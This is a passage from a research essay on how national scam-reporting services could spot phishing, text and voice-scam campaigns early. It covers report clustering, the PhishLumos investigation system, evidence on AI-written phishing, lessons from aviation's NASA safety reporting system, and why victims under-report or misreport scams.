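For *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), researchers used embeddings to group scam messages posted on Reddit. Two of them then read 50 messages from each group and merged overlapping groups. Some types of scam were consistent enough to suggest that scammers were sharing templates, so even matching by wording would probably catch some of the messages people report.

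Embeddings group messages too broadly, so fake parcel texts from two unrelated gangs will land in the same group. A sudden rise in reports in that group is still worth a public warning, whoever sent the texts. But a broad group normally gets more reports, so it needs a higher alarm threshold. A phone network also can't block texts by meaning alone without blocking those from real delivery companies, so it still needs a signal such as a web address.

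### What scammers still reuse

However a scammer words the message, the victim needs some way to respond or pay. Websites, phone numbers and bank accounts take money or effort to set up, so scammers tend to use each one for many victims.

In a university experiment by Czybik and colleagues, an AI model wrote a separate email for each target, but the emails still shared details that could have exposed the campaign. The university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails in the researchers' test. The emails came from a limited set of invented senders, though, and the researchers note that those names could have been a reliable signal for a filter. Each link ended in its own random string, so no two full web addresses were the same, but a service that compared only the domains would have found many emails pointing to the same few sites.

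Real phishing emails are connected in similar ways. In Park and colleagues' data, the 10,352 emails that asked only for a cryptocurrency payment contained 2,539 different wallet addresses, about one for every four emails. Phone numbers are becoming more useful too. In an older collection the researchers used for comparison, the share of fake invoices that directed victims to a call or messaging service rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025.

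The details that connect one report to another, such as a phone number, may be in an attachment. Nearly two thirds of the PDFs that Park and colleagues found were fake company invoices asking the recipient to call or send a message. Emails with a PDF also had much shorter text. Someone who reports only a screenshot of such an email may leave out the phone number.

Any one of these signals can still fail. *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams, found one web domain in messages from 13 different scammers, but another scammer supplied a new cryptocurrency address for each payment and said each was valid for only 30 minutes. Combining signals makes grouping less dependent on any one of them. *EPhishCADE* (2025) does this by comparing phishing URLs by both page content and the infrastructure behind them.

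### How PhishLumos finds a campaign from one web address

In *PhishLumos*, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026) built a system that investigates a single suspicious web address and tries to find the rest of the campaign. That address could come from one person's report, so the system doesn't have to wait for several matching reports.

PhishLumos starts with records of past scans of the address. Many phishing sites show automated scanners an error page or redirect them to the real company's website, as 77% of the addresses in the researchers' test did. PhishLumos treats this behavior as a reason to investigate further, but not as proof of a scam.

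A language model then selects which lead to follow. It can look for other sites on the same server, sites with related security certificates, or domains registered in a similar pattern. If the scammer keeps changing servers, the model can check whether the servers all belong to the same hosting network.

Once several connections point to the same campaign, PhishLumos writes seven to ten possible rules for recognising its addresses. A rule might cover any address that contains a certain string and appeared between certain dates. The system tests each rule on a sample of past scans and drops those that are too broad. Ordinary filters can then apply the remaining rules without a language model. Writing and testing several rules was essential, because a version that wrote only one and didn't test it found a median of 2.2% of a campaign's addresses.

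The researchers tested the full system on 103 campaigns with 6,020 addresses. Analysts at JPCERT/CC, Japan's national response centre for computer security incidents, had checked each address by hand between January 2023 and March 2025. The rules covered an average of 93% of the known addresses in a campaign, and all of them in at least half of the campaigns. The rules also found 77,391 addresses outside the dataset. Of these, 80.5% were later flagged by at least one VirusTotal scanner, and the rest could be undetected scams or addresses the rules matched by mistake.

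There was one false positive among 1,000 harmless addresses, a rate of 0.1%, but with so few mistakes to count, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. A separate check on popular websites found no false positives, but those may not be the sites most at risk. A rule based on a server is more likely to block a small shop than a popular site, because the shop may rent space on the same server as a scammer.

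PhishLumos had a median lead of 192.8 hours, or about eight days, over JPCERT/CC's verification. But the language model it used dates from April 2025, after the last addresses in the dataset, so the researchers must have calculated this lead from historical records. One published rule covers almost six months of a campaign. If PhishLumos wrote its rules with access to records from late in a campaign, a live system would do worse.

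PhishLumos's lead is also measured against expert verification, which may come long after the first victim or report, so it doesn't show that PhishLumos would find a campaign before the public did. Somebody also still has to give PhishLumos the first address.

An extended version of the study included a live test, which avoids some of these problems. According to Help Net Security's *PhishLumos* (2026), the researchers started from 600 difficult addresses and found another 192,407 in six months, 92% of which were later flagged by at least one scanner.

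PhishLumos takes about a minute to investigate an address, at a cost of $0.25. The British public sends SERS about a million emails a month, and investigating one address from each would cost about $250,000 a month. The researchers intend PhishLumos for a small number of high-priority addresses, so a national service would first have to remove duplicates and triage the rest.

### When the infrastructure changes too

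In the live test, PhishLumos produced rules for only 322 of the 600 starting addresses (53.7%), according to The Brighter Side of News' *New anti-phishing system finds scam networks by mapping domains, IPs, and certificates*. The system works less well when scammers use disposable infrastructure, change it quickly or hide on a hacked legitimate site, where a broad rule could also block the owner's legitimate pages.

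Frequent changes of website also split up the reports. The table applies the ETH Zurich report rate and timings to a campaign that reaches 1,000 people at once, with the recipients divided evenly between domains. The service counts reports for each domain separately and has an alarm threshold of three reports.

| Domains in the campaign | Expected reports per domain | Domains that reach the threshold in 30 minutes | Domains that ever reach it |
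|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4.7 | About 5 | About 17 |
| 200 | 0.47 | Usually none | 1 or 2 |

With 20 domains, there is a 99% chance that at least one sets off an alarm within half an hour. If an investigator can then connect it to the other 19, the service can block the whole campaign. With 200 domains, each domain reaches only five people, and the chance of any alarm within half an hour is about 7%, even though people send just as many reports. The service would have to connect the domains before counting reports, or investigate single reports.

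If the scammer also keeps the infrastructure separate, only the method is left to link the messages, such as how a gang builds its emails or hides its pages from scanners. *Beyond isolated phishing emails* (2026) compares emails on many such features at once. It found connections that often lasted for long periods and that a standard clustering method had split into fragments. Phishing activity seemed to evolve gradually, with small habits persisting as the content changed.

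Scammers may find it harder to change their methods than their domains. But a shared method is weaker evidence of a shared sender, because different criminals can buy the same phishing kit. It may also take many emails to recognise a method. Matching by method is therefore better suited to tracking a known group over months than to raising an alarm in a campaign's first hour.

### Whether people still report convincing emails

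Clustering can't help if nobody sends a report. Several recent experiments suggest that AI-written emails arouse less suspicion or get more clicks, though the experiments don't measure how many people report the emails.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues asked 70 people to rate how suspicious emails seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. AI-written phishing emails averaged 2.75, while real phishing emails reported to APWG averaged 4.44. The AI-written emails even seemed slightly less suspicious than the genuine emails in the same study, which averaged 3.11. But the genuine emails came from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and may have looked odd to a modern reader.

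The raters were also not the emails' intended targets. A typical AI-written email contained only one or two real details about its target, and the model had invented most of the other names and organisations. The actual target might notice that a supposed mutual friend doesn't exist, but might also find the real details more persuasive than a stranger would.

Clicks are closer to real behaviour. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 people into four groups. The click rate was 12% for control emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails produced with human help. With about 25 people in each group, the 54% figures could be off by 20 percentage points either way, but the gap between them and the control group is too large to be due to chance.

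Czybik and colleagues could have measured reports on a much larger scale, but their university had told staff to delete suspicious emails. Their results do suggest one reason why people might report fewer personalised AI emails. In a follow-up survey, which only 19 people completed, recipients of these emails said they had felt little pressure to click. Employers teach staff that time pressure is a warning sign, so a trained employee may not report an email that lacks it.

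A drop in suspicion may not cause an equally large drop in reports, because many people who recognise a phishing email already don't report it. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), 30 people identified 74.7% of the simulated phishing emails, while only about 10% of recipients in the large workplace trials reported one. People look more carefully when they know they are being tested, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

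If AI cut the number of people who recognise a fraudulent email as fraud by a third, and the same share of them still reported it, the ETH Zurich report rate would fall from 9.4% to 6.3%. A campaign could then reach 50% more people before setting off the same alarm. That would seriously weaken detection of small campaigns but would hardly matter for one that reached 100,000 people.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 56 studies of AI-written phishing and found little evidence connecting what people recognise with what they then do. Someone can suspect that AI wrote an email without realising it is a scam, or realise it is a scam and still click. Researchers could test reporting directly by sending AI-written and human-written versions of the same scam to random halves of a workforce and comparing how many people report each version, and how quickly.

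### Cloned voices

People seem to be poor at telling whether a voice is human or AI. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short clips to 22 people. Human speakers and AI voices read the same four scam scripts, and listeners classified the voice correctly 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Many relied on pauses and filler words such as "um", but the researchers had written these into the scripts that both the humans and the AI read.

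That study was small and used generic AI voices rather than copies of people the listeners knew. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment with cloned voices. Listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time, and they correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time. Training people to listen for particular cues helped only modestly.

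Neither experiment shows that people can't recognise a scam call. Bhatti and colleagues used only scam clips and asked listeners only whether the speaker was human. A person who can't tell that a voice is artificial may still know that a bank would never ask them to move their savings. That kind of knowledge helps less when the caller sounds like a relative.

### Why reports of calls are harder to match

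People can forward a scam email with its links and attachments, but after a call they can usually report only the number and what they remember. The number may be false, and scammers often change it. Everyone who gets a recorded message hears the same words, but an AI caller can respond to each person differently, so two victims of the same campaign may remember quite different conversations.

People who recognise the scam quickly learn the least about it. Chen and colleagues analysed AI-generated scam conversations and found that the caller claimed authority from the start, while offers of help and favours became much more common over the first six turns. Someone who hangs up after the first sentence can report that "the bank's fraud team" called, but targets of many other campaigns can report the same thing. The caller may not say which account to send the money to until much later.

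A service can make these reports easier to match by asking for specific facts, such as who the caller claimed to be, what they wanted, and any number, website or account they gave. When reports of near misses don't include an account number, the service has to get it from victims, their banks or a honeypot that keeps the caller talking.

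## What makes people report a scam they did not fall for?

Someone who recognises a scam text is already safe and can delete it. Reporting it takes extra effort and mostly protects other people. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Everyone benefits from a shared warning whether or not they helped produce it, so each person has a reason to leave the reporting to others. A single report is also unlikely to change anything, since SERS now receives about 526 reports for each scam it removes.

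The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a version of this problem in 1985, which he called the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose n people receive the same message, one report is enough to trigger a warning, and the warning is worth b to each of them. Reporting costs c, so a person who reports gets b − c. A person who stays silent gets b, but only if somebody else reports. If everyone stays silent with probability q, the two choices are equally good when:

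q^(n−1) = c/b

If the burden of reporting a message is a tenth of the benefit of the warning, each of two recipients will report it 90% of the time. With ten recipients, each reports it 23% of the time, and with 100, only 2.3%. The expected number of reports stays at about two however many people receive the message, but the chance that nobody reports it rises from 1% with two recipients to almost 10% with 100.

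People report scams far more often than the model predicts. At one organisation in F-Secure's test, staff reported 47% of the phishing emails, a rate that the model produces, at these costs, only for groups of four or five people. The model also overestimates what people gain from a warning, because somebody who has already spotted the scam has little use for one. Most people who report must therefore have some other motive, such as habit or a sense of duty. For 50 years, aviation has given people a more selfish reason to report.

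### How aviation gets pilots to report

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but there was no system for telling other airlines (Hooey, 2021, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*). Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place, and all 92 people on board died.

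The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the following April. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences, so they had good reason not to report to it. By August it had agreed that NASA would receive the reports instead. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), which sets out the current rules, the FAA expected people to report more if a third party kept them anonymous. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with FAA funding.

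Anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics, may report a hazard or a near miss. The form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details, in case NASA's analysts need to ask questions. The analysts then stamp the strip with the date, return it as a receipt without keeping a copy, and remove anything in the written account that could identify a person or company. But NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

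Reporting also gives a pilot some protection from penalties. If the FAA learns of a mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence provided four conditions are met. The mistake must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years, and the pilot must have sent NASA a report within ten days of the mistake, or of when they should have noticed it.

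This addresses the free-rider problem, because a pilot who cares nothing for other people's safety still has a reason to report. The system receives about 100,000 reports a year (Wiles, *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, 2025), and each takes about half an hour to complete (PolicyRisk, *Pilots' safety whispers get NASA form refresh*, 2025). People will evidently put up with a long form if they get something in return. However, not every report is a separate decision to write to NASA, because airlines can also send it copies of reports from their internal systems.

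The protection's effect is hard to isolate because ASRS has offered it alongside confidentiality and a neutral host for decades. Nobody has measured how many lives the system has saved, and NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) states that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented. It lists more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 safety alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. It also credits ASRS with a part in several important changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical stages of a flight.

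### A version for cybersecurity

*That Was Close! Reward Reporting of Cybersecurity "Near Misses"* (Bair, Bellovin and colleagues, 2018) proposed a Cyber Safety Reporting System based on aviation's ASRS. Organisations would voluntarily report attacks and near misses to a neutral body so that researchers and other companies could learn from them. The 2017 draft also considered compulsory reporting, which would produce better data and make companies bear more of the cost of poor security. But it would be difficult to introduce and might cost more than it was worth.

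In a blog post, *Voluntary Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2017), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, gave two reasons for concentrating on near misses. The first is that they are easier to report anonymously. An account of one landing at a busy airport needn't reveal the pilot, but an account of a breach affecting 145 million people plainly identifies the company. A failed attempt to use the same security hole could have happened almost anywhere. The second is that a company that fought off an attack has much less to fear from lawsuits and regulators.

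Both reasons apply even more strongly to a member of the public who received a fake delivery text, because thousands of other people received it too and the person who reports it admits to nothing. But Bair and colleagues designed their system for organisations that can give detailed technical accounts, not for people forwarding texts.

The proposal attracted interest but does not seem to have led to a national system. In *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, Knake, Shostack and Wheeler (2021) reported on a four-month workshop at Harvard with more than 70 experts. They supported near-miss reporting as a complement to formal investigations and urged Congress to help create a system for it. They also concluded that companies were unlikely to cooperate fully with voluntary investigations, so an investigating board would probably need the power to demand evidence. Any voluntary scheme may meet the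 same reluctance, though the investigations they had in mind were of successful attacks, where a company has much more to hide.

*Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) found that organisations still concentrate on reacting to incidents. The European Union's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity defines a near miss, but researchers have not yet agreed on what counts as one in practice.

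One example from van Steen and colleagues is a 2016 fraud in which thieves used false payment instructions to try to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank. An employee at Deutsche Bank noticed that one instruction said "fandation" instead of "foundation" and asked about it, which prevented further losses of about $850 million to $870 million. A thief with a language model would be much less likely to make that spelling mistake.

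Van Steen and colleagues class both reporting and deleting a phishing email as "human active" near misses, meaning that a person noticed an attack and acted to stop it. That makes sense for studying how people avoid harm, but only an employee who reports the email warns anyone else.

### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

Protection from penalties matters a lot to a pilot, who may lose a licence and a career, but not to somebody who spotted a scam and did nothing wrong. It could matter to an employee who has already clicked. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research showing that companies punish employees over phishing tests more often than they reward them, and that people in some companies can risk losing their jobs. An employee who expects to be punished has a reason not to report a click.

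An employer could copy aviation by promising not to discipline anyone who reports their own click within, say, an hour. The workplace experiments didn't test such a promise. Some scam victims might also need one. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), based on a survey of 5,173 American adults, quotes a woman who lost money in a fake "secret shopper" job and was afraid that the police would charge her for the part she had unknowingly played. Aviation's rules would not have reassured her, because their protection doesn't cover criminal conduct.

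Pilots are also experts describing events in their own field. In February 2026, they sent 69% of the 8,846 reports NASA received. Hooey quotes Charles Billings, who helped create ASRS, as saying that the value of reports lies in carefully studying the stories people tell, not in counting them. Early warning of a mass text scam instead depends on counting matching reports, and the people who send them may not have written anything. Stories matter more for phone calls, which leave little else to match.

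ASRS is also slow compared with most fraud, because two experts take up to three days to screen each report. That would have been quick enough in 1974, when the hazard was a fixed one, a mountain, and the crash came six weeks after the near miss. But most people who click on a phishing email do so within little more than an hour. A three-day check would help only against slow scams, such as a fake investment that takes months to drain a victim's savings, or a "Hi Mum" number that stays in use for weeks.

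Scammers can also react to what people report, unlike the mountain near Dulles that pilots told NASA about. They can change their methods after a public warning, and they can send in false reports themselves. Returning the identification strip would make false reports harder to deal with, because a service that keeps no record of who reported what can't learn whose reports to trust.

In both fraud and aviation, a rise in reports can mean more incidents or more willingness to report them. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls* discusses a New York Times analysis which found that the number of certain near misses in NASA's database had more than doubled in a decade. The newspaper couldn't tell whether flying had become more dangerous or people had become readier to report. NASA attributed its record number of reports in 2023 to a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says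 ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. It received over 100,000 reports that year and issued 243 alerts, 52% more than in 2020. But the pandemic meant far fewer planes flew in 2020, so some increase was almost certain.

Employers who send simulated phishing emails know how many they sent, so a rise in the report rate must come from a change in the emails or the staff, not from more attacks. A national service doesn't know how many scams the public received, and surveys give only a rough idea. Gallup found that 41% of American adults said they faced at least one attempted scam a day in 2025, while AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) gives 58% for a poll in February 2026. That gap is too wide to be chance, and probably reflects how the pollsters asked more than a surge in scams. With an estimate this uncertain, a service could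 easily mistake a change in people's willingness to report for a change in the amount of fraud.

### Buttons, reminders and a box of chocolates

Making reporting easier seems to have the largest effect. At one organisation in F-Secure's test, staff with a report button reported four times as many of the test emails as staff without one. There seems to be no comparable test of one-tap reporting against forwarding a text to 7726. The difference in effort there is at least as large, so one-tap reporting probably increases reports a good deal, though some of the extra reports will be accidental.

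Feedback also helps, as it did in the earlier ETH Zurich experiment when employees were told that they had correctly reported a phishing email. It is easy to send automatically, and it shows people that somebody has read their report.

The evidence on training is mixed. In Verizon's 2025 data, recently trained employees had a report rate of 21%, compared with 5% among others, but there was almost no difference in clicking. DomainTools quotes Verizon's estimate that each training changed the click rate by only 5% in relative terms. If the gap in reporting is real, training does little to help people recognise phishing, but it persuades those who do recognise it to report it instead of deleting it. An early warning system would benefit from the extra reports even if the training prevented no clicks.

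However, the gap may have other causes, since Rozema and Davis's trial found no significant effect of training on reporting. For example, a company that trains its staff every month probably also gives them a report button and thanks them for using it.

An experiment by Lain, Jost and colleagues suggests one way to reconcile these findings. Between August and October 2021, the researchers sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 randomly chosen employees of a Swiss company with about 60,000 staff. They divided these employees into nine groups. Employees who fell for an email either saw a training page immediately, received a link to it the next morning, or got no training. Within each of these conditions, one third of employees got a warning email, copied to their manager, each time they fell for an email, and another third could win a prize for reporting.

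Among employees who had fallen for at least one phishing email, 23.6% of those who received neither training nor a warning fell for exactly two. The figure was 21.2% with immediate training alone and 14.0% with warnings alone. The difference between training and warnings was not statistically significant, but the warnings worked at least as well without teaching anything about phishing. Most of the employees interviewed had closed the training page without reading it. Lain, Jost and colleagues conclude that employees benefit from the reminder rather than the training's content.

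These results are about falling for phishing rather than reporting it. But if reminders also prompt people to report, the effect should fade within weeks, which would fit Verizon's high report rate in the 30 days after training. A monthly note asking staff to use the report button might then do as much as a course.

At the start of the experiment, employees in the reward groups received an email promising a box of chocolates to anybody who correctly reported a phishing email. The IT department posted the boxes in weekly batches. The paper's abstract says only that rewards "do not improve secure behavior", but the researchers measured reporting as well as clicks. The reward made no significant difference to how many simulated emails people reported, how accurate their reports were, or how often they fell for a simulation.

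This result is tentative. The main comparison was between 480 people who were offered chocolates and 510 who were not. With groups that small, the study would have had roughly an even chance of missing a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of people who reported anything. Only a few of the people interviewed remembered the offer, so the experiment partly tested the effect of an email that many employees had not read or had forgotten.

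In interviews, nearly all of the 25 employees said that a prize wouldn't influence them, and some disliked the idea. One said, "I report the ones I see because I have to". These employees had volunteered to talk, and 20 had fallen for at least two of the three simulations, so they don't represent the whole company. Still, their answers fit with the fact that the volunteer's dilemma fails to predict how people behave. Employees seem to treat reporting as part of the job, and a small prize adds little motivation. A large one might produce more reports, but it would also give people a reason to report everything in their inbox.

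Members of the public have no such job, and no employer to remind them. Reports surged after a television programme mentioned SERS, which suggests that appeals to public spirit may work, but these appeals rely on people remembering where to send a scam.

Reporting services would also need the capacity to handle more reports. Gallup's figures imply that about 100 million American adults face at least one attempted scam every day. If 9.4% of them each reported one attempt, matching the reporting rate in the ETH Zurich experiment, services would receive nearly ten million reports a day. Staff could read only a small fraction of these. A national service may gain more from recruiting reporters in groups that now send few reports than from raising the total number of reports.

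### Why victims tell their bank and not the authorities

People who have lost money to a scam have a stronger reason to report it, because they want the money back. Gallup asked about scams in 2025 that had cost the respondent or someone in their household money, and found that victims had reported 79% of them to at least one organisation. They reported 55% to a bank or other financial institution, but only 13% to the FTC or federal law enforcement. AP-NORC's figures for people who said they had been scammed are similar, at 58% for banks and card companies and 15% for federal law enforcement.

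Victims report scams to the police less often than to banks but more often than to federal agencies. In Gallup's survey, 18% of victims had told state or local police, compared with 25% in a survey by AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Pew Research Center found that 26% of people who had lost money to an online scam or attack had told law enforcement of any kind. Victims report about four times as many scams to banks as to federal agencies, so a campaign that is obvious from bank records may barely show up in government data.

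Many people don't know where else to report a scam. In Gallup's survey, 65% of adults said they would not know where to report a $5,000 scam. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) describes a poll in which 55% were very or extremely confident that they could report a scam to a bank or card company, but only about a quarter felt that way about reporting one to the government.

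When the victim had told nobody, respondents said the victim had not expected a report to get the money back (75%), had not expected it to stop future scams (64%), or had been unsure where to report (58%). By Gallup's percentages, only about 100 respondents could have answered this question, so the figures are approximate. The pessimism had some basis, since the victim recovered nothing in two thirds of all the scams, and victims who did report were more often dissatisfied with the outcome (53%) than satisfied (30%).

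Journalists often say that victims don't report scams because they are ashamed. Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz (2026), in *Scams in the US are at a record high*, write that most victims are too embarrassed to report. Their investigation for the Associated Press and the documentary series Frontline included interviews with 58 Americans who had lost between several thousand dollars and $4 million. All said they felt alone and confused afterwards, and many had faced ridicule from friends and family.

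But the case that opens their article points to another problem, which is that a report may lead nowhere. Simon, a widower who lost $800,000 to a woman he had met online, was too ashamed to tell most of his family, but he did go to the local police and the FBI. He says nothing came of it and the police told him to give up on the money. A second scammer then offered to put him in touch with the Secret Service for a fee. Using leaked documents and cryptocurrency wallet addresses, the journalists traced his money to a scam compound in Myanmar with thousands of victims. Cases like his can therefore contain evidence that links one victim to many others, if somebody investigates them.

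Banks can also discourage victims from coming forward. Debra Fox, who lost $58,000 in a romance scam, said a representative of her bank told her she would be responsible for any fraud linked to her accounts. Other victims said banks abruptly froze or closed their accounts. Only one of the 58 got any money back, through a settlement with her bank.

These 58 people are not typical. Their losses were far larger than the $500 median in Gallup's survey, and journalists are more likely to hear from people with a grievance. Their accounts show how a bad response can discourage victims from reporting, but not how often that happens.

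### How much fraud the official figures miss

Americans reported $15.9 billion in losses to the FTC for 2025, according to Mendoza and colleagues, while Gallup estimates that the true total was about $68 billion. For 2024, reported losses were about $12.7 billion, and the FTC estimated the true total at close to $200 billion. The reported share of losses could be nearly a quarter or about 6%, depending on which estimate is right.

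Gallup's total rests on a small number of people. About 6% of its 5,173 respondents, or roughly 300, said they had personally lost money to a scam in 2025. The average loss across all the scams they and others described was more than ten times the median, so a few very large losses account for much of the money. A few more or fewer such losses in the sample would change the estimate by billions of dollars. Gallup also asked only about each household's most expensive scam and left out identity theft in which the victim was not deceived. Even so, both estimates are so far above the reported losses that most of the money is almost certainly missing from the FTC's figures.

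In Gallup's data, victims were more likely to report a scam to federal agencies when they lost more money. They reported 3% of scams that cost less than $125, 11% of those that cost between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more. This probably explains why the FTC's figures include nearly a quarter of the losses that Gallup estimates, even though federal agencies hear of only 13% of scams.

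This makes scams that take small sums look less important than they are, but doesn't necessarily hide them. At these rates, a campaign that takes $50 from each of 1,000 people would produce about 30 federal reports. One that takes $5,000 from each of ten people steals the same amount but would produce only two. An agency that ranked campaigns by reported losses would put the second far ahead, at $10,000 against $1,500, even though it had received 15 times as many reports about the first.

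### Which scams come to light late

Campaigns with few victims are the most likely to escape notice, and detection takes even longer if the victims don't realise what is happening. Frontline's *Inside the World of Scams* (2026) features a woman who kept sending money to a man she had met online, despite months of warnings from everyone in her life, although part of her knew he did not exist. A report button would not have produced an early warning from her. The people around her had recognised the scam, but reporting services mostly ask people to forward messages they have received themselves, and friends and relatives may have none to forward.

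Some scams also target people who rarely report them. At the report rates from the ETH Zurich experiment, a scammer running a slow campaign would have contacted about 14 office workers by the third report, but about 40 shop workers. If report rates among the public vary as much, a national service would regularly detect scams against some groups later than scams against others.

Different age groups encounter different scams. AP-NORC found that among people who encounter scam attempts, those aged 60 or over were more likely than those under 30 to have seen fake tech support (50% against 30%), fake charity appeals (41% against 14%) and impersonations of a friend or relative (21% against 6%). Older people saw more scams on Facebook, and younger people more on Instagram. A reporting service with mostly young users would be less likely to detect a wave of calls from scammers posing as grandchildren,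 a scam that voice cloning makes more convincing.

Gallup also found that people with lower incomes, people of colour and people without a university degree were more likely to have been scammed, but that rates were similar across age groups. In the same survey, scams were more likely to cause hardship in households earning less than $80,000. Losing $100 may badly hurt a poor household, yet people are least likely to report losses of that size to a federal agency.

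Statisticians can partly correct for these gaps when they estimate total fraud. If victims report 3% of small losses and 20% of large ones, each report of a small loss represents about 33 scams and each report of a large loss represents five. But this weighting can't produce an earlier warning, because there is nothing to weight until the first report arrives.

The same caution applies to figures on AI. In Gallup's survey, respondents said 12% of the scams had involved AI or a deepfake, whereas about 2% of complaints to the FBI in 2025 referred to AI. The two sources cover different victims and kinds of crime, but the gap probably also exists because Gallup asked respondents directly about AI, while the FBI relied partly on keywords in what people chose to write. Adding a question about AI to a complaint form would probably raise the official count, even if scammers used AI no more than before.

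## How can a real campaign be told from mistaken and malicious reports?

Most emails that employees report as phishing are harmless. *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a Microsoft blog post launching an AI agent that sorts these reports, puts the share of false alarms above 90% in most organisations. The post gives no data for this figure, and a high figure helps Microsoft sell the agent. A Microsoft study, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), gives the figure some support. Experts examined 93 randomly chosen emails that Microsoft employees had reported and judged 11 of them (12%) malicious. Because the sample is small, the true share of malicious emails could be anywhere from about 7% to 20%.

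### Why other studies found more accurate reports

Excluding reports of simulated phishing, accuracy in the ETH Zurich experiment was 18%, which is within the range that fits Bono's sample. The experiment's overall average of 68% seems to contradict Microsoft's results because about 60% of the reports that Lain and colleagues counted were of simulated phishing, and so correct by definition.

The 18% figure also depends on what counts as a mistake, and it becomes 51% if a report of spam counts as correct. Spam and passcodes also made up more than a third of the texts that people reported to 7726.

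A good email filter makes users look less accurate at reporting phishing, because it leaves them little to report except genuine mail that looks odd. When Virus Bulletin (2026) tested add-on security products for Microsoft 365, Microsoft's own filter stopped every phishing sample before it reached the add-on products.

People also make fewer mistakes when reporting takes more effort. *I didn't click* (Pilavakis, Jenkins and colleagues, 2023) examines 984 reports that a British university's help desk received over nine months. The help desk told only 22 reporters (2%) that their email was not phishing. There was no report button, so people had to find the right address, and the researchers suspect that this discouraged casual reports. The true error rate may be higher, because staff usually sent one standard reply to all reports with similar subject lines instead of reading each one. Still,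 staff said that mistaken reports were rare. A report button probably lowers accuracy but brings in many more reports.

### What further reports add

If a reported message has a 10% chance of being harmful, Bayes' rule gives the chance after more people report it. The calculation uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Each further report multiplies the odds by L, the number of times likelier a recipient is to report a harmful message than a harmless one:

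odds after k further reports = (1/9) × L^k

If L is 3, one further report raises the odds to 3/9, a 25% chance. Two raise it to 50%, and four to 90%.

Real people may be less discerning. In Bono's trial, professional analysts working without AI classified 82% of the malicious emails and 35% of the harmless ones as malicious, so their L was only 2.3. At that ratio, four further reports would raise the chance to 77%. The analysts did have a reason to be suspicious, since they earned four points for spotting a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one.

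The formula also leaves out everyone who received the message and didn't report it. Suppose 9% of recipients report a harmful message and 3% report a harmless one. A mailing to 1,000 people should then draw about 90 reports if it is harmful and 30 if it is harmless, so five reports would suggest it is harmless. An employer can look up how many people received an email, but a national service usually can't, so it may treat a handful of reports as stronger evidence of harm than they are.

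### Mistakes that many people share

Multiplying the odds for each report works only if people make their mistakes independently. Suppose a bank sends its customers a genuine but clumsy email, with an urgent tone and an unfamiliar web address. Thousands of people may report it for those same two reasons, so the thousandth report adds almost no evidence to the first.

Of 100 reported messages in this example, ten are harmful, nine are genuine but as alarming as a real scam, and 81 are ordinary. People are three times as likely to report each harmful or alarming message as each ordinary one. The table compares this example with the earlier one, in which L was 3 for every message.

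| Further reports | Chance of harm if mistakes are independent | Chance of harm if nine genuine messages look like scams |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 22% |
| 2 | 50% | 36% |
| 4 | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 53% |

More reports can separate the ten harmful messages from the 81 ordinary ones, but not from the nine alarming but harmless ones. The chance that a message is harmful never exceeds 10 in 19, or 53%, however many people report it. The service needs another kind of evidence, such as the bank confirming that it sent the email.

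Volunteers who vote on suspected phishing sites at PhishTank have sometimes mislabelled legitimate ones. *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) examined PhishTank's records from February to September 2007 and found 42 decisions that PhishTank had later reversed. Voters had wrongly labelled 39 of these sites as phishing, including eBay's main address and 30 sites belonging to legitimate banks. Twelve of the 42 wrong decisions had been unanimous. The 42 reversals are a tiny share of the 176,366 completed votes, but they include only the mistakes that somebody disputed.

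Moore and Clayton also identified 161 users who had voted mostly on sites where people disagreed. These users had voted on the same sites nearly 90 times as often as chance would predict, and the researchers concluded that well-meaning people were probably making the same mistakes. But part of that overlap comes from how the researchers chose the users. Voters disagreed on only about 3% of submissions, so the votes of people who concentrated on those sites were bound to overlap.

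### Sorting reports step by step

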